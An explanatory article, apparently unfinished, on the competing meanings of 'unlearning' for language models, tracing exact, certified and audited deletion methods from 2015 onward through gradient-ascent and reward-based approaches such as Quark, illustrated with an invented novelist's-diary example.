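# What "Unlearning" Means for Large Language Models: The Objectives Behind One Word

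## What a language model can be asked to forget

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning research that tries to remove something from a model after training. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work used it narrowly, for cases where someone asks a company to erase her records and the company has to remove their effect from its model as well as delete them from its files. Researchers working on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also use it for making a model stop producing harmful text, lose its knowledge of a person or a subject, or decline certain questions. A method that does one of these jobs well may do nothing for another.

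### Training, weights and probabilities

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability and spreads the rest over all the other tokens. To produce an answer, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, so a model might answer it correctly 90% of the time.

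The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on what came before:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. A three-token phrase whose tokens get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18.

Training sets the weights, which start at random values. A program runs through a very large body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the average of $-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ over the tokens. A token that the model assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Developers call this long initial stage pre-training, and CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* is a gentle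 introduction to it.

Fine-tuning follows pre-training. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, defines it as adapting a pre-trained model to particular tasks or a particular domain by training it further on data for that purpose. The training process is much the same as in pre-training, but it uses far less text and starts from the existing weights. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a predictor of web text into a model that answers questions politely and declines some of them. Many "unlearning" methods also work by fine-tuning, but with an unusual goal.

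Once the weights are fixed, the developer usually wraps the model in other software, such as hidden instructions and filters for inputs and outputs. A user who gets no answer can't tell from that alone whether the cause is the weights or the surrounding software.

### Why there is no row to delete

In a database of writers, deleting the row that holds a birthplace removes the birthplace and leaves every other row unchanged. A developer can likewise find a document in a training dataset and remove it, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes. Removal becomes harder once training has turned the files into weights. Each step of training on a document shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, and later steps on unrelated documents shift the same weights again, so nobody can identify weights that hold only that document. *LLM Unlearning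 for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes individual facts as entangled with other things the model has learned, so changing one can disturb seemingly unrelated knowledge.

For a long time, researchers relied on intuition to judge how much this overlap matters. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested it directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models, of 254 million weights each, on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. During a final stretch of training, they let biology articles change only the reserved part. This stretch ranged from none of the training in one model to all of it in another, with the other four models in between. The longer the stretch, the less of the network biology shared with everything else. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model, aiming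 to remove knowledge of biology while leaving the rest alone, and compared the results with the same model before removal.

The researchers measured the side effects at a fixed amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text, which cuts the probability of a typical biology token to about two-thirds of its former value. With two of the removal methods, damage to other subjects was about a quarter as large in the least entangled models as in the most entangled one. With the third, the most entangled model had only 1.3 times as much damage as the least entangled ones, and the error ranges overlapped. The models are tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that the special training may have changed other things besides entanglement. But the data and the removal methods stayed the same throughout, so this is decent evidence that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage.

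Entanglement also seems to be related to whether a fact comes back. According to *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), a simple statistical model could use a fact's connections to predict, before any removal, whether the altered model would later answer truthfully or make something up. It predicted this fairly well, scoring up to 0.834 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the relationship reversed between one removal method and another, so it isn't safe to assume that well-connected facts survive.

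The one clean way to remove a document's influence is to take it out of the dataset and train a new model from scratch. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2025) notes in its report on a roundtable that this is expensive, and impractical as a response to many separate requests. It adds that if the aim is to change how a model behaves, it can be hard to work out which data to leave out.

### An invented example: the novelist's diary

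In an invented example, a company trains a language model on a large collection of text that includes a novelist's leaked diary and newspapers that repeat some of the diary's facts, such as her birthplace. When users ask where she was born, the model names the right town 90% of the time. The company then trains a second model the same way, leaving out the diary but keeping the newspapers. The second model names the right town 40% of the time.

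The diary is the forget set, the examples whose effect is to go. Everything else, newspapers included, is the retain set. The second model is the retrained reference. (Strictly, it stands for a whole family of models, since training involves random choices and no two runs end with quite the same weights. Take the 40% as an average over such runs.)

The 50-percentage-point gap between the two models is the diary's training influence on this one question. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar measure, which Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020 for single training examples. It is the probability of a correct prediction when training included the example, minus the probability when training left it out. The diary version uses a whole set of examples instead of one, and measures the effect on a question about that set.

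Now suppose that four people come to the company, and that each of them asks it to make the model "forget" the novelist.

#### Delete the diary's effect

The novelist's lawyer wants the model to be as it would have been if it had never trained on the diary. Success means matching the retrained reference, so the right figure for the birthplace is about 40%, not zero. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that unlearning should remove only the additional knowledge the model gained from training on the forget set.

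One illustration uses a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still gets the circles right, because many other circles remain in the data, but it doesn't get the star right. The birthplace in the diary is something like a circle, because newspapers also reported it. A quarrel that the diarist recorded nowhere else is like the star, so the model should forget it.

A score of 40% on one question proves little, since the company could tune the model to produce that number without settling the dispute. The changed model has to match the retrained reference in all its behavior, including its skills. If the diary taught the original model to write convincing pages in her private voice, and the retrained reference can't do that, the changed model shouldn't be able to either.

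#### Remove all knowledge of her

A second person wants all information about the novelist removed from the model, whatever the source, including the newspapers as well as the diary. The natural comparison is now a model trained without any text about her, and accuracy on her birthplace should fall to what that model would get by guessing.

The developer must also decide what "about her" covers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, raise the same problem with a real novelist, Stephen King. A request to forget him might cover the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show that the boundary can be too narrow or too broad. A developer who removes only the copyrighted images may miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while one who removes everything to do with comic books, spiders and the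 colours red and blue removes far more than Spiderman.

#### Stop the model insulting her

Suppose the model is sometimes rude about the novelist when users provoke it. Unlearning succeeds here if the model almost never insults her, whether or not it is provoked, and its other behavior doesn't change. For example, it should still name her birthplace 90% of the time. The rudeness may not come from any particular document, because a model can learn to be rude from text that never mentions her. The target is a policy that someone has to choose, because the training data doesn't settle what counts as an insult, such as whether a fair summary of a savage review does.

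#### Block questions about her

The last request is for the product to give no answers about the novelist. The request is met only if the product refuses every time, including when the user misspells her name or asks which writers come from her home town. The company could train the model to decline, or it could leave the weights unchanged and put a filter in front of the model. With the filter, the product names her birthplace 0% of the time, while the model behind it still does so 90% of the time. A filter also has to recognise the novelist to block questions about her, so the system as a whole still holds information about her. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about filters for Spiderman.

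#### How the requests come apart

The table takes the best case for each measure, in which it does exactly what its designers intended.

| Measure | Names the right town | Diary's effect gone? | Knowledge of her gone? | Insults gone? | Questions blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the diary | 40% | Yes | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Remove everything about her | At guessing level | No, it overshoots | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
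| Train against insults | 90% | No | No | Yes | No |
| Filter in front of the model | 0% (90% behind the filter) | No | No | Mostly, as a side effect | Yes |

The entry is "overshoots" because the model has also lost what it learned about the novelist from the newspapers, which were never part of the lawyer's request. She would hardly complain about that loss, but the company would not have ended up with this model if it had trained without the diary. Yoon and colleagues state explicitly that a correctly altered model should still be able to give information that is also present in the remaining data.

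On the birthplace question, the filtered product is 40 points away from the retrained reference, only 10 points closer than the untouched model, even though its score of 0% looks like the most thorough forgetting in the table. The filter is also separate from the weights, so it would no longer apply if they left the company.

Removing all knowledge of the novelist doesn't stop the model from writing about her either. A user can put her name and a few details in the prompt and ask for something cruel, and the model can write it without having learned anything about her in training. The model may also keep answering questions about her, but make up the answers. Yoon and colleagues accept this as an expected consequence of removing evidence and note that properly retrained models do it too, but someone who wanted the model to say nothing about her would consider it a failure.

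### One word for all four

Official definitions have widened along with the research. NIST's glossary of January 2024 describes machine unlearning as a technique that enables a user to request the removal of their records from a trained model, which is close to what the novelist's lawyer wants. The 2025 wording in NIST's *machine unlearning* entry also covers removing "unwanted capabilities or knowledge" from a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), but the method is still to remove the influence of specific training data points. That method is well suited to the diary but poorly suited to "everything the model knows about her", because nobody has a list of the relevant data points.

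The *Machine Unlearning* page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, defines the aim as reducing performance on some tasks while preserving it on others, and doesn't mention training data. By that standard, a model that names the birthplace 0% of the time is better than one that names it 40% of the time, which is the opposite of how the lawyer's request would rank them.

The general encyclopedia definition is now the widest. It covers removing private data, copyrighted material, harmful content and dangerous abilities without rebuilding the model. The diary would count as private data and the insults as harmful content.

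## Deleting named training records, 2015–2021

The novelist's lawyer, who wants the model as it would have been without the diary, is using "unlearning" in its oldest technical sense. Researchers developed it on systems much simpler than chatbots, such as spam filters, malware detectors, recommendation engines and small image classifiers. They wanted the model that retraining without the deleted records would produce, or something statistically close to it, but without the time and computation that retraining takes.

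### Data lineage and three reasons to forget

Deleting a record leaves behind whatever a system has already computed from it. A film site, for example, turns its users' ratings into similarity scores between films, then uses the scores to predict what other people will like. Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), call this network of copies, computations and derived data the data's lineage. They wanted systems that could remove a record along with its lineage.

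One of their reasons was privacy. They cited an attack on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, that inferred six purchases per user with 90% accuracy for more than a million users. Their second reason was security. An attacker can slip doctored examples into a malware detector's training data so that it misses real malware, and the operator then needs the detector to forget those examples. Their third reason was usability. A member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after deleting the search.

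Repairing a system that behaves badly was therefore part of unlearning from the start, and later work on harmful outputs is closer to the original idea than a history based only on privacy would suggest. The larger change is in what people ask a model to forget. In all three of Cao and Yang's cases, someone can name the records to remove, and success means matching a system retrained without them. Cao and Yang treat finding those records as a separate problem that a user or operator has to solve first, but nobody can list the records that made a chatbot rude.

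### Subtracting a record from a sum

Suppose a "model" is just the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. If the system stores their sum, 50, and their count, 5, it can work out the average, 10, without looking at the numbers again. To delete the 30, it subtracts 30 from the sum and 1 from the count:

$$\frac{50-30}{5-1}=5$$

Averaging 2, 4, 6 and 8 from scratch also gives 5. The shortcut therefore gives exactly the same result as retraining, and it takes two subtractions however many numbers there are.

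Cao and Yang's method is to rewrite a learning algorithm so that it depends on the training data only through a few stored sums of this kind:

$$\text{model}=\text{Learn}\Big(\sum_i g_1(x_i),\ \dots,\ \sum_i g_m(x_i)\Big)$$

Each function $g_k$ turns a training record $x_i$ into a value the system can add up. To remove one record, the system subtracts that record's contribution from each sum and reruns the last step. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that some spam and malware filters use, fits this pattern well because it needs only counts. If 50 out of 200 malicious scripts contain a certain feature, the classifier estimates the feature's probability among malicious scripts at 25%. After deleting one script that contains it, the estimate is 49/199, or 24.6%.

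"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" (Cao and Yang, 2015) adapted four real systems, changing less than 1% of the code in each, and compared the results with retraining. It measured completeness as the share of test inputs on which the altered and retrained systems gave the same prediction. By this measure, a wrong prediction counts in the method's favour if the retrained system makes the same mistake.

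| System | What it does | Retraining | Removing one record | Predictions that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit | Recommends items | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 100% |
| Zozzle (a re-implementation) | Detects malicious JavaScript | 1 day 2 h | 0.99 s | 100% |
| Social network spam filter | Detects spam posts | 30 min | 0.02 s | 99.4% |
| PJScan | Detects malicious PDFs | 0.157 s | 0.156 s | 100% |

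Unlearning was no faster than retraining for PJScan because its dataset had only 65 files, so starting and stopping the program took up most of the time. PJScan still illustrates the security motive. The clean detector caught 81.5% of malicious PDFs. This fell to 46.2% when doctored files made up 28.2% of the training data, and returned to 81.5% after unlearning. Matching the retrained reference and fixing the bad behavior were the same task here, because the operators could identify the files that caused the problem.

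Deleting a record is harder when an algorithm learns in rounds, because each round depends on the one before, and removing the record can change them all. Cao and Yang start from the finished model, subtract the record's contribution, and run the algorithm until it settles again. For PJScan this took 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 42 for retraining. The result is exact if the algorithm can settle in only one place, or if it might have started from the adjusted model anyway. Cao and Yang expected exceptions to be rare. But Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues object in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that the method can drift arbitrarily far from the right answer unless the number of rounds is small, and deep neural networks learn over a very large number of rounds.

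### Exact retraining equivalence

Training is partly random, so the retrained reference is a set of possible models. Cao and Yang counted unlearning as complete if the system agreed with at least one of the systems that retraining could produce. This requirement is fairly weak because it doesn't depend on how likely retraining was to produce that system.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, set a stronger requirement. They treat training as a random draw from a range of possible models, and require deletion to draw from the same range with the same probabilities as retraining without the deleted records. They begin the paper with a real case. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, had emailed one of them that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data. Researchers had trained thousands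 of classifiers on the collection.

Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset, $F$ the forget set and $M$ the removal procedure. Exact retraining equivalence then means that, for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$P\big(M(A(D),D,F)\in T\big)=P\big(A(D\setminus F)\in T\big)$$

where $D\setminus F$ is the retain set. $T$ can stand for any property a model might have. It could be the set of all models that classify a particular scan as healthy, for example. If retraining would produce such a model 37% of the time, removal must do so 37% of the time too. (Ginart and colleagues wrote the condition for one record at a time, but it extends to a whole forget set without difficulty.)

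Retraining from scratch always satisfies the condition, so the hard part is satisfying it with less computation. Ginart and colleagues did this for k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into groups around a chosen number of centers. One of their two methods rounds the centers to a grid during training. Each center is an average of many points, so removing one point barely moves it and usually leaves its rounded position unchanged. The program checks saved records of the training run to see whether any rounded center would have moved. If none would have, the existing model is already what retraining would have produced. Otherwise, the program retrains. Across six datasets, their methods were on average more than 100 times faster than retraining, and the groups were about as good.

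They also separate deletion from privacy, which people often confuse. A system that publishes its whole dataset can still support perfect deletion if it leaves out the deleted record from then on, even though it does nothing to protect the people whose records remain.

### Retraining only a piece

Bourtoule and colleagues adopted the same definition of exact unlearning and tried to meet it for neural networks. They deliberately left out Cao and Yang's security motive, arguing that undoing the damage from doctored data requires much less than their own guarantee provides. This omission made the meaning of "unlearning", if anything, narrower in 2019 than in 2015.

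SISA stands for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training. The developer splits the data into $S$ separate shards, trains a model on each without sharing information between models, and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. To save more time, the developer also divides each shard into $R$ slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. Retraining can then start from the weights saved just before the deleted record's slice was added.

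For a single request, sharding makes retraining about $S$ times faster, and slicing can multiply that by up to $(R+1)/2$. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices, which would make retraining at most 510 times faster, and only if the record is in the last slice. Averaged over all slices, their assumptions about training time imply that slicing makes retraining only about 1.5 times faster, for an overall speed-up of 30 times. Handling several requests together reduces the speed-up further, because they fall in different shards. Eight random requests would affect nearly seven of the 20 shards on average, which lowers the expected speed-up to roughly 4.5 times. The measured speed-up was 4.63 times for eight requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers.

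On those two datasets, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image classification task with 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. The share of images whose correct label was among the top five guesses also fell by 19.45 points, because each model had seen too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points. The gains from sharding disappear once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

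*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that SISA's exact guarantee holds only when deletion requests are non-adaptive, meaning that people don't choose what to delete in response to the models they have seen. But users might well do this, for instance by requesting deletion after a model reveals something about them. To handle such requests, the paper proposes choosing the shards independently of one another, which gives a weaker, approximate guarantee.

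### Approximate equivalence and certified removal

Exact equality is a lot to ask of a quick change to the weights. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a measured amount of difference. Their definition, called $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified removal, requires that for every set $T$ of possible models

$$P(M\in T)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(A'\in T)+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad P(A'\in T)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M\in T)+\delta$$

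where $M$ is short for the model after removal and $A'$ for the model retrained without the deleted data. Guo and colleagues also state this for one record at a time. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact equivalence.

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If retraining would produce a model with some property 20% of the time, removal may produce one between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time, plus a small allowance, $\delta$, for rare failures of this bound. In the experiments, $\delta$ was 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point. But the experiments mostly used $\varepsilon=1$, which allows a factor of about 2.72. The same 20% could then become anything from about 7% to 54%, a much looser guarantee than the word "certified" may suggest.

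Requiring only that the changed weights be close to the retrained ones isn't enough. Guo and colleagues show this with a model in which each training record controls its own weight. If the record was never in the data, its weight is exactly zero. If a removal method shrinks the weight to 0.0001, the result is extremely close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero knows the record was there.

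Their own method estimates how the record shifted the weights and reverses the shift in one step, which leaves a small error. To hide the error, they add random noise to the training objective before training begins. The errors add up with each removal, and when the noise can no longer hide them, the system retrains from scratch. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, a removal took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training. Oddly shaped digits were harder to remove than typical ones because they had moved the weights further.

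In one experiment, Guo and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to convert film reviews into lists of numbers, then trained a linear classifier on those numbers to predict whether each review was positive. They could remove a review's influence from the classifier in 0.07 seconds. They removed nothing from RoBERTa itself, which had been trained on public text that they assumed nobody would ask to delete. The mathematics only covered models whose training has a single best solution, and deep networks don't have one. In 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo's *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* could still count only a handful of certified methods without that restriction.

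The definition of certified removal borrows from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the outcome. A model trained under a strict enough limit meets the certified removal standard for a record even if the developer does nothing when the request arrives. But strict limits reduce accuracy. At $\varepsilon\approx0.1$, a fully private network read house numbers with 22.7% accuracy, while a version that used certified removal for its final layer reached 71.2%. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this whole approach because they want a deleted record to have no influence at all. More data won't settle this disagreement over whether making a record's influence too small to detect counts as forgetting.

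### What a matching model may still know

Neither definition promises that the model will stop giving the answer. If the company removed the whole diary with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, its model would have to name the novelist's birthplace between about 36% and 44% of the time, averaged over many runs, because the retrained reference does so 40% of the time. Leaving the model at 90% would break the guarantee, and so would bringing it down to zero. (Some later researchers dispute that the retrained reference is the right standard for this reason among others.)

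Like Cao and Yang's completeness measure, the definitions do not account for the quality of a model's answers. If the diary was the only source that corrected a newspaper's mistake, a model that meets the definition should go back to repeating the mistake.

### Membership inference as an audit

A membership inference attack is an attempt to infer from a model's behavior whether a particular record was in its training data. Models tend to assign higher confidence to examples they were trained on, so unusually high confidence is a clue. Successful deletion should remove this clue. Guo and colleagues point out that certified removal limits every attack of this kind, including those not yet invented.

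An auditor can test a claimed value of $\varepsilon$. Suppose the auditor is given a model that is equally likely to have had a record removed or never to have trained on it. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, nobody can correctly guess which more than 52.5% of the time. If the auditor is consistently right 70% of the time, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.85, so the claim of 0.1 is false.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built a more elaborate audit on this principle. They add a random half of a pool of data batches to the training set, then use the removal method to delete that half after training. A program examines the final model and guesses which batches were deleted and which were never used. It can skip batches it is unsure about. If removal works, about half of its guesses should be right, and the researchers convert any consistent excess of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

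They ran the audit on an image dataset and on text by Shakespeare. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$, consistent with their guarantees. Methods without one, such as training the model to do worse on the forget set or training it further on the retain set, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. At $\varepsilon=50$, two probabilities may differ by a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, so a guarantee at that level would rule out nothing of interest. These quick methods failed badly by the standard of retraining equivalence, although they might still serve someone with a different aim.

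The audit can refute a claim of deletion but cannot confirm one, because a low bound may mean either that the deletion worked or that a better attack would have found something. The auditor also has to repeat the training and removal many times, control the data, and know the starting weights. The novelist's lawyer could not run the audit with access only to a finished chatbot.

### Forged training records

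The company might instead show her a log of a training run that never used the diary. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that such a log may prove nothing, because the company could have produced the same weights with or without the diary.

The reason is that neural networks usually learn from averages. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce the same average change. In the earlier example, 2 and 8 average 5, and so do 4 and 6. If someone asks the company to delete the 8, it can leave its model alone and replace 2 and 8 with 4 and 6 in the log. An inspector who repeats the step from the log will get the recorded result. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and compare it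 to a child who builds a castle with Lego bricks borrowed from several friends. When one friend wants his bricks back, the child paints them to look like another friend's and insists that his were never in the castle.

They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For steps that had used a particular image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose effect on the weights was closest to that of the original batch. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining difference in the weights was about $10^{-6}$. It stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when they could draw on only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset. An inspector has to tolerate some difference because the same training step can give slightly different results on different hardware. They also proved that forgeries exist for any tolerance above zero, given large enough batches and unlimited freedom to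 collect more data.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't be defined by looking at a model's weights, and that this invalidates every existing approximate method. The first conclusion seems right, because if the test is whether some training run without the record could have produced these weights, a company may be able to pass without changing the model. The second goes too far. Guo and colleagues' definition compares how often removal and honest retraining produce each kind of model, and a company that picks its batches to imitate a deleted record isn't retraining honestly. Thudi and colleagues themselves accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but say that someone still has to check that the company used one. Their experiment was also small. They forged a sample of single training steps on a simple network, and acknowledge that stricter checks might catch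 the forgeries, which would then lead to better forgeries.

A serious problem of evidence remains, because the definitions describe how a procedure behaves over many runs, while the person who asked for the deletion gets one model from one run. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise calls definitions tied to a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes replacing them with a statistical test of outputs. Under the definitions discussed here, a test on the finished model may reveal that a deletion failed, but passing the test doesn't confirm that it succeeded. To confirm that, an outsider would need grounds to believe that the removal procedure has the properties claimed for it, and proof that the company ran it on the right records. For that proof, Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, a family of techniques for proving that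 a computer carried out a stated calculation.

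## Forgetting text sequences and unwanted behaviour, 2022–2023

The exact and certified methods did not suit large language models that already existed. In 2022, researchers began fine-tuning trained models to stop producing particular text, which needed less compute. This worked on models with billions of weights, but it changed what counted as success.

### Gradient ascent on a text sequence

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) addresses a request much like the one from the novelist's lawyer. It cites the chatbot Iruda, which was the subject of a privacy lawsuit in 2021 after it generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers.

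Ordinary training works out the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and then steps the opposite way. Gradient ascent steps along the gradient instead. For a token sequence $x_1,\dots,x_T$, Jang and colleagues maximize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

which is the quantity that pre-training minimizes. A higher loss means a lower probability, so this is a form of likelihood suppression: training a model to give chosen text a lower probability.

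Gradient ascent from the finished model doesn't retrace the original training steps on this text, because those steps started from different weights and had many other steps in between. It also has no natural stopping point, since the loss grows without limit as the text's probability approaches zero. If the company applied gradient ascent to the novelist's birthplace, the probability the model gives it would fall from 90%, past the retrained reference's 40%, and on towards zero, and nothing in the objective would mark 40% as the place to stop.

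Jang and colleagues therefore needed a stopping rule, and they based it on two measures. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens in the sequence that the model ranks first when given the true text up to that point. Extraction likelihood imitates an attacker who knows the beginning of the text and wants the rest. The model continues from the first few tokens, and the measure records what share of the ten-token runs in its continuation also occur in the true remainder. A 30-token continuation contains 21 such runs, so 7 matches give an overlap of 33%. The final score averages over every possible starting length:

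$$\text{EL}_{10}(x)=\frac{1}{T-10}\sum_{t=1}^{T-10}\text{Overlap}_{10}\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\,x_{\ge t}\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation. A sequence counts as forgotten once both scores are no higher than the model's average on 10,000 passages that were never in its training data. For the largest model they tested, those thresholds were 5.53% for extraction likelihood and 34.02% for memorization accuracy.

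Jang and colleagues used three sizes of GPT-Neo, a model trained on a large public text collection, the Pile. They drew 32 passages of 200 tokens each from a list of 15,000 known to be fairly easy to extract, then applied gradient ascent until the passages met the threshold. They averaged the results over five such draws.

| Model size (weights) | Extraction likelihood | Memorization accuracy | Nine language tasks (accuracy) | Four dialogue tasks (F1 score) |
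|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9% → 1.0% | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6% → 1.9% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4% → 1.6% | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model was almost undamaged. Forgetting 128 passages at once hurt models of every size, but forgetting them in four successive batches of 32 did almost no harm. The damage also depended on the type of text. After the same number of passes over eight passages, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points on the language tasks when the passages were Enron emails and 4.5 points when they were background sections from patents.

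### What remained of the older definition

The forget set was still specific text from the training data, and the motive was still a person's right to have data deleted. The method was still supposed to take less computation than retraining, and Jang and colleagues estimated that it took 3.5 million times less.

Jang and colleagues compared their models with OPT, a family of models trained on deduplicated text, and with a method that adds randomness to the choice of each token. Unlike earlier work, they did not use a retrained model as a reference. They also left out membership inference, explaining that they cared about extraction of specific sequences and not about privacy risk in general.

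Their threshold is a rough substitute for a retrained model, since it is based on how the model treats text it has never seen. But it sets only an upper limit. The largest model finished with an extraction likelihood of 1.6% on the forgotten passages, well below the 5.53% it scored on unfamiliar text. Judged against a retrained model, that suggests the unlearning went too far.

Average unseen text is also the wrong comparison for a passage that other documents repeat. In one of their examples, the model continues a list of HarperCollins office addresses from the back of a book. It reproduced the whole continuation before unlearning and only about 3% of it afterwards. A model trained without that one book could probably still produce the addresses, because the publisher prints them in many other books. The addresses are like the circles in Triantafillou and colleagues' illustration.

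Jang and colleagues named their approach "knowledge unlearning", a broader term than their tests support. Both measures check whether a model can continue a passage, not whether it can answer a question about what the passage says.

### Different purposes, different measures

In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) worked on image classifiers, but they were early to say that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application. If the forget set reflects a bias, they want the model to make as many errors on it as possible, because the model should never give those labels again. If the forget set holds mislabelled examples, the model should stop confusing the classes involved. If a user has asked for deletion, the error on the forget set should be only as high as that of a model retrained without it, because a conspicuously high error could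 let an attacker infer that the user's record was in the training data.

Their method, SCRUB, starts with a copy of the original model and trains it to match the original's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set. This raises the error on the forget set, which suits removing bias but not protecting privacy, so they add a rewinding step for privacy. The developer saves the model after each pass through the data, measures the final model's error on similar examples that it never trained on, and goes back to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. Jang and colleagues also used unseen examples to set their target, but they accepted any memorisation score below it, whereas rewinding selects the closest match.

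A claim that a method "forgets better" is therefore meaningless until someone says which of these measures applies. In all three of Kurmanji and colleagues' applications, the forget set was still part of the training data, but work on language models had already begun to relax this requirement.

### Quark: unlearning without a forget set

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) aimed to "unlearn" toxicity, unwanted sentiment and repetition in GPT-2. It appeared in May, five months before Jang and colleagues' paper. The method used a reward, a program that scores text for the property in question, and did not try to find the documents from which the model had learned these habits.

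Quark repeats three steps. First, the model writes continuations for a large set of prompts, and a reward function scores them. The program then sorts the continuations by score into equal groups (five for toxicity) and gives each group its own tag. Finally, the model trains on all the groups, learning to produce the kind of text that matches each tag, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model's probabilities. When the finished model is used, the software puts the best group's tag in front of the prompt.

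For toxicity, the reward came from Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 prompts and tested on 10,000 other, non-toxic prompts, sampling 25 continuations of each. The original GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the test prompts, compared with 3.5% after training with Quark and 4.4% with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On prompts for short stories, which Quark had not trained on, the rate fell from 61.0% to 1.8%. Perspective provided both the training reward and the test score, so some of the improvement could come from learning its quirks. But human judges who compared pairs of texts also rated Quark's as less toxic more often than GPT-2's, 21% of the time versus 7%.

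The sentiment experiment shows how far the word had moved, because Lu and colleagues ran it in both directions. With neutral prompts, about 50% of GPT-2's continuations were positive. After "unlearning" negative sentiment the figure was 95.0%, and after "unlearning" positive sentiment it was 2.75%. Nobody would describe the second result as deleting the influence of cheerful documents. It is a change of policy, and the same algorithm can push the policy either way. (The paper's full title hedges by printing the last word as "[Un]learning".)

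Repetition is even harder to trace to a source, so deleting some set of training articles would be unlikely to prevent it. GPT-2 tends to repeat itself when the software always picks the most likely token. After ordinary training on Wikipedia articles, 69.2% of the two-token sequences it generated were repeats. Quark reduced this to 39.9%, and to 18.8% when combined with an older training method aimed directly at repetition.

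Lu and colleagues describe their task as similar to model editing, "but for rewards rather than datapoints". They compared Quark with the original model and with other ways of steering text, which makes sense for a change of policy. Their results are not evidence that the toxic behavior was removed, because the model trains on the toxic group as well as the others, and at every stage it wrote more toxic text when given that group's tag. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the tag before a public release, and expect this to reduce the unwanted behavior without fully preventing it.

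### One method for harm, copyright and falsehood

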